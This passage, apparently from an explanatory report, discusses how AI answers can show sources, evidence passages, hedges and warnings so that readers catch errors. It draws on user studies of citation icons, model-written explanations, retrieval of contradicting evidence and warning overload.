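A source display can make claims easier to check, or it can just make the answer look well researched. The icons in Warren and colleagues' experiment could do only the second, because participants saw a screenshot and couldn't open anything. Participants who saw icons still reported slightly more trust than those who saw percentages. A product that adds rows of logos to its answers might therefore gain some trust without helping anyone find a mistake.

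Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured error detection directly. Participants checked details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted detail, or a language model's explanation of why the detail was right.

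| Aid | Speed | Judging the details |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | Slowest | Good, and possibly best for complex details |
| Three matching paragraphs | Faster | About as accurate as with the full article |
| Explanation from a model | Faster | Participants accepted more of the details and caught fewer errors |

The paragraphs and the explanation both saved time, but only the paragraphs left readers about as able to spot mistakes. An explanation is more text like the answer, and it can repeat the mistake persuasively. The prompt made this more likely by telling the model to justify the detail even when it was false. The model sometimes explained why the detail was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Asking for the strongest evidence against each detail might work much better, so the experiment is stronger evidence against explanations that defend an answer than against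 explanations in general.

Irons and colleagues' software searched for paragraphs that share words with the extracted detail, a method that could hide contradicting evidence in a RAG system. Their paragraphs all came from a single article, so a search for a wrong location would often still find the passage with the right one. With several documents, a search for "the footbridge closed in 2021" would tend to find the two blogs and could easily miss the city record. The reader would see two passages that agree with the answer and feel more certain of it. An evidence panel should search separately for passages that contradict the claim and show the best one next to the support, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

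Small differences in layout probably also matter. Warren and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people often ignored sources that appeared only as links, and engaged with them more when they could open the evidence inside the answer. Their own interviewees preferred menus that open within the conversation to pop-up windows, and wanted to see the exact excerpt behind each claim. Showing that excerpt requires a stored link from each sentence to a passage, like the one that made CAMS's claims quicker to check.

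### Hedges, labels and too many warnings

An operator can express doubt in the sentence itself or in a separate label next to it. A hedge in the sentence stays when someone copies the text into an email, and it can give the reason for the doubt in a few words. However, Du and colleagues' results suggest that the hedge may be lost if another model summarises the email. Words like "may" and "probably" also mean different things to different readers. A separate label can show an exact number and lets the sentence report the source faithfully, but it disappears when someone copies only the text, and readers may not know what the number measures.

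In Warren and colleagues' study, people who saw source icons together with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt were the most likely to feel that they had enough information to judge the answer. They rated it significantly higher on this than people who saw the speech bubble. These results don't settle the choice, because either the icons or the sentence could have helped, and because people who feel well informed can still miss errors.

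When a source is doubtful, it seems best to state the reason for doubt in the sentence and put the rating, the passage and any contradicting evidence in a label or panel underneath. "One blog gives 2021, but there is no official record to confirm it" is useful even to a reader who never clicks anything.

Warnings also get less useful as their number grows. Suppose a long report contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and its reader has time to check 20:

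| Claims with a warning | Wrong claims among them | Errors found by checking 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 7 |
| 60 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever time is limited. Warning about 60 claims covers more of the errors than warning about 20, but the reader finds fewer of them. Warning about every claim helps no more than picking claims to check at random. A notice at the bottom of every answer that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it doesn't show which sentence to check first.

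Extra warnings can also make people reject true claims. In one earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues review, highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. The right number of warnings therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a drug dose, an operator might accept many false alarms, because following a wrong figure could injure someone. For the closing date of a footbridge, it makes more sense to state well-supported claims plainly and hedge only if the date comes from a blog alone or the city's record contradicts it.
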